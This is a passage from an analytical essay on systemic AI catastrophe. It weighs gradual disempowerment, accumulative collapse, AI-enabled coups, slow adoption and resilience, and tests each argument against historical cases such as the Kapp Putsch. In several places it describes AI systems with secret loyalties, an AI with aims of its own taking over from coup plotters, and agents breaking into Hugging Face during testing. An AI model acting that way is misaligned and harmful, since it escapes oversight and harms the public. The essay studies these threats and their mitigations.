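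The change could look like progress for a long time. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. People might also remain comfortable while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new ways to create and share art but little power within modern states. In the worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

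Unlike the society in Bales's polycrisis, which would like to respond but no longer can, the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe could still respond but have lost their reason to. This can happen without anything breaking, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the protection must come from managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

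Countries with large oil revenues provide a partial test of this argument, because their governments depend less on taxpayers. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens few political rights, as the argument predicts, but they also spend heavily on those citizens. Norway was already a democracy when companies found oil there in the 1960s, and it has remained one, so institutions may outlast the dependence that helped to create them. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so we can't learn from Norway what happens when a state needs none of these things.

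### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, in which a very powerful AI causes an abrupt disaster, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the accumulative case, a disturbance in one place spreads through connected systems and grows as errors build on one another, until it pushes the whole network past a tipping point. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission makes little difference but their combined effect can be irreversible.

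Kasirzadeh illustrates her argument with a thought experiment set in 2040, so the details are not forecasts. In it, criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, fabricated evidence has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

A triggering event distinguishes Kasirzadeh's argument from the other two. Gradual disempowerment needs no final shock, and neither do two of Bales's three end states. If Kasirzadeh is right, the trigger could be modest and might have nothing to do with AI. Investigators might then blame the trigger and overlook the accumulated weakness, much as American officials publicly blamed a 46-cent chip. She leaves the measurement of the tipping point to other research. This is a gap in her account, because without such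 a measure nobody can tell whether a society is close to collapse or in a temporary decline.

The argument also requires a collapse to be permanent, which it may not be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise divides AI's systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and stresses that different risks amplify one another. But it cites research that considers a collapse without later recovery to be possible but extremely unlikely. Accumulated harms could kill many millions of people and still not be existential.

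*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both assume AI keeps advancing while people lose power. The assumption is harder to defend in Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a society with failing power grids and a shrinking economy would struggle to build and supply data centres. The harm AI caused might therefore slow its development. In Kulveit's scenario the economy prospers, so AI development could continue.

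### Seizing power without soldiers or officials

The arguments so far don't require anyone to want the outcome. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers people who would deliberately use AI to seize power. It focuses on future AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, cyberattacks and weapons development. The paper points out that even dictators now rely on other people, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. An AI workforce could replace these people, who might otherwise refuse to take part. The most likely plotters would be heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

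Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. AI systems could be loyal only to the person at the top of an institution. They could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people could also have exclusive access to the most powerful AI and use it to prepare a coup while everyone else relies on weaker systems.

Germany's Kapp Putsch of March 1920 is a useful test of their premise. A brigade that the government had ordered to disband marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor. Senior army commanders refused to send troops against it, and the elected government fled. But many civil servants would not carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down much of the city, including its public transport and power supply. Kapp gave up after four days.

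The episode supports the view that a coup needs the cooperation of many people. Software under Kapp's control could have kept the power stations running and issued his money, with far fewer workers to walk out. But refusal also helped the plotters, because the army's commanders declined to fight them. An automated army that took orders only from the elected government might have stopped the brigade before it reached Berlin. A payment system that required a lawful minister's approval would have blocked Kapp's access to money, as the bank's officials did. Automation therefore makes a coup easier only if the plotters control the software or can change whose orders it follows. This is one failed coup, and in many successful ones the soldiers followed orders.

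To address this question of control, Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies check their systems for secret loyalties, make rules against misuse and share their best models with several parties. They also propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Different suppliers' models often make the same mistakes but are less likely to share a secret loyalty, so using several suppliers should work better against a plot than against an error.

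A successful AI-enabled coup would be planned, so it would not itself be an emergent failure, but it could be part of one. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, with few people able to supervise it. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters, by acting on their ambition, would have given it the opportunity to take over.

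### Interactions that reduce harm

Harms can also weaken one another, though Bales mostly sets these cases aside. He concedes in his notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, that AI might make governments more capable, and that a polycrisis might make people more wary of an AI takeover. Some of the failures described earlier did lead to corrections. Regulators tightened circuit breakers after the Flash Crash, and OpenAI began requiring closer monitoring of its agents after the Hugging Face breach.

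Such corrections can reverse the result. In the example with three harms, suppose one of them alarms people so much that it adds 20 per cent to the capacity for dealing with each of the others, instead of removing 20 per cent. That harm still grows to 16.7, but the other two stay at 10, and the total falls from 50 to about 37. If two of the three harms have this effect, the total is about 27, which is less than the 30 they would have caused separately.

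Bales leaves these interactions out because he is studying a future in which things go badly wrong, and he expects harmful interactions to dominate there. This is a reasonable way to study a possible failure, but a scenario chosen because it goes badly cannot show that harmful interactions are more common. The argument therefore supports a warning that amplified harms could combine into a catastrophe, but not a prediction that they will.

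Bales's mechanism offers a partial reply. An accident leads to regulation only if people notice it, agree on the cause and act, all of which requires response capacity. Corrections would therefore become less reliable as harms accumulated. Corrections can also be slow. The American stock market's new thresholds took effect almost three years after the Flash Crash, and the courts took about twenty years to reject the Post Office's reading of its contract. If several serious harms arrived within a few years, corrections at that pace might come too late.

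### Slow adoption and resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. Once a method is invented, companies must still develop products from it, and people and organisations must change how they work. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around electricity.

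Narayanan and Kapoor find that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Even popular products may have less effect than their popularity suggests. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI spreads this slowly, each harm should appear on a small scale first, leaving time to respond. They cite the circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash as an example, and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

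This objection seriously weakens scenarios in which many harms arrive together, such as Kasirzadeh's 2040. But the figures on working hours are more than two years old, and AI companies have adopted the technology much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect most of the risk to come from using AI, not from developing it. The Hugging Face breach happened during development, so slow adoption by hospitals or banks would not have prevented it. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also counts against the objection. Hospitals had already begun using a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms.

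Slow change is not necessarily safe either, because it can gradually disempower people. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably more right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but she thinks the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Extra time helps only if people use it to preserve their influence, and rising wages or cheap services may give them little reason to.

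Societies can't take resilience for granted, either. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Human Resilience in the Age of AI* (2026), the vast majority of 386 experts said people need to build a coordinated system of resilience, starting with institutions. The center had invited more than 4,000 people, and it warns that the sample was not random. Those who replied may have been unusually worried, so the survey is better evidence of what concerned experts recommend than of how resilient societies are.

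### Technology that works too well and technology that breaks

*Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies* (Karpf, spring 2023) distinguishes two kinds of failure that warnings about AI tend to confuse. A technology can work as intended and cause harm when many people use it. Apple's AirTags find lost keys, but stalkers can hide them in a woman's bag. A technology can also work much less well than its makers claim, as Theranos's blood tests did. Karpf thought AI was more likely to do harm in the second way, because companies and governments would build unreliable tools into systems that people depend on.

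The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Apple responded to stalking by warning people when an unknown AirTag was moving with them. Faulty products instead call for independent audits, open data and penalties for hiding mistakes. Karpf's sharpest criticism is that people who warn of all-powerful AI repeat its makers' advertising and distract from products that do not work. By this standard, the polycrisis argument looks confused, since it depends on AI being able to replace workers while also being unreliable enough to cause blackouts.

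There is no contradiction if these are different systems or, as with Horizon, the same system doing different tasks. The two kinds of failure can also make each other worse. If AI replaces a power company's experienced staff because it works well on most days, fewer people will know what to do when it fails. A reader commented under Karpf's essay that large companies may adopt AI that works badly because it lets them dismiss staff and they no longer depend on satisfying customers. In that case, people could lose influence even to AI that does their work badly.

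Karpf's evidence is dated. He wrote that Google's chatbot Bard invented a book when he asked about one of his own, and he dismissed claims that human-level AI was close. But his distinction is still useful, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were both highly skilled hackers and failures as test subjects.

### Whether the warning is any use

A warning that harms will combine unpredictably may seem to give no guidance, because it includes no date, cause or first sign. Any disaster would appear to confirm it, and a decade without one would not count against it.

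Bales tentatively suggests focusing on preventing extreme concentrations of power, because these play a part in all three end states, and on protecting society's ability to think about problems and cooperate. Society can prepare in this way without knowing how a catastrophe would happen, since a health service with spare beds or a trusted statistics office is useful whichever harm comes first.

The advice is too general to settle hard choices, and its two parts can conflict. A government with broad powers to remove disinformation might protect public knowledge while gaining the kind of control that Bales fears. Spare capacity also costs money every year, as NORAD found when it asked for a separate test computer and was refused. Sienicki and Sienicki's step-by-step approach helps because blocking one essential step lowers the risk from that path, even if the other steps are uncertain. For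 example, buying critical AI from several suppliers could stop a plotter who controls only one of them.

Researchers could also test parts of the argument by stating in advance what they expect to see. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a lasting fall in labour's share of the American economy from its usual 60 per cent should eventually weaken workers' political influence. If it doesn't, their case is weaker. To test the polycrisis argument, researchers could compare how quickly governments dealt with a cyberattack or a disease outbreak with and without another emergency already under way. A consistent delay during another emergency would support INTERACTION and show which institutions most need spare capacity. If governments usually responded just as fast or faster during another emergency, harms would be less likely to combine in the way Bales describes.
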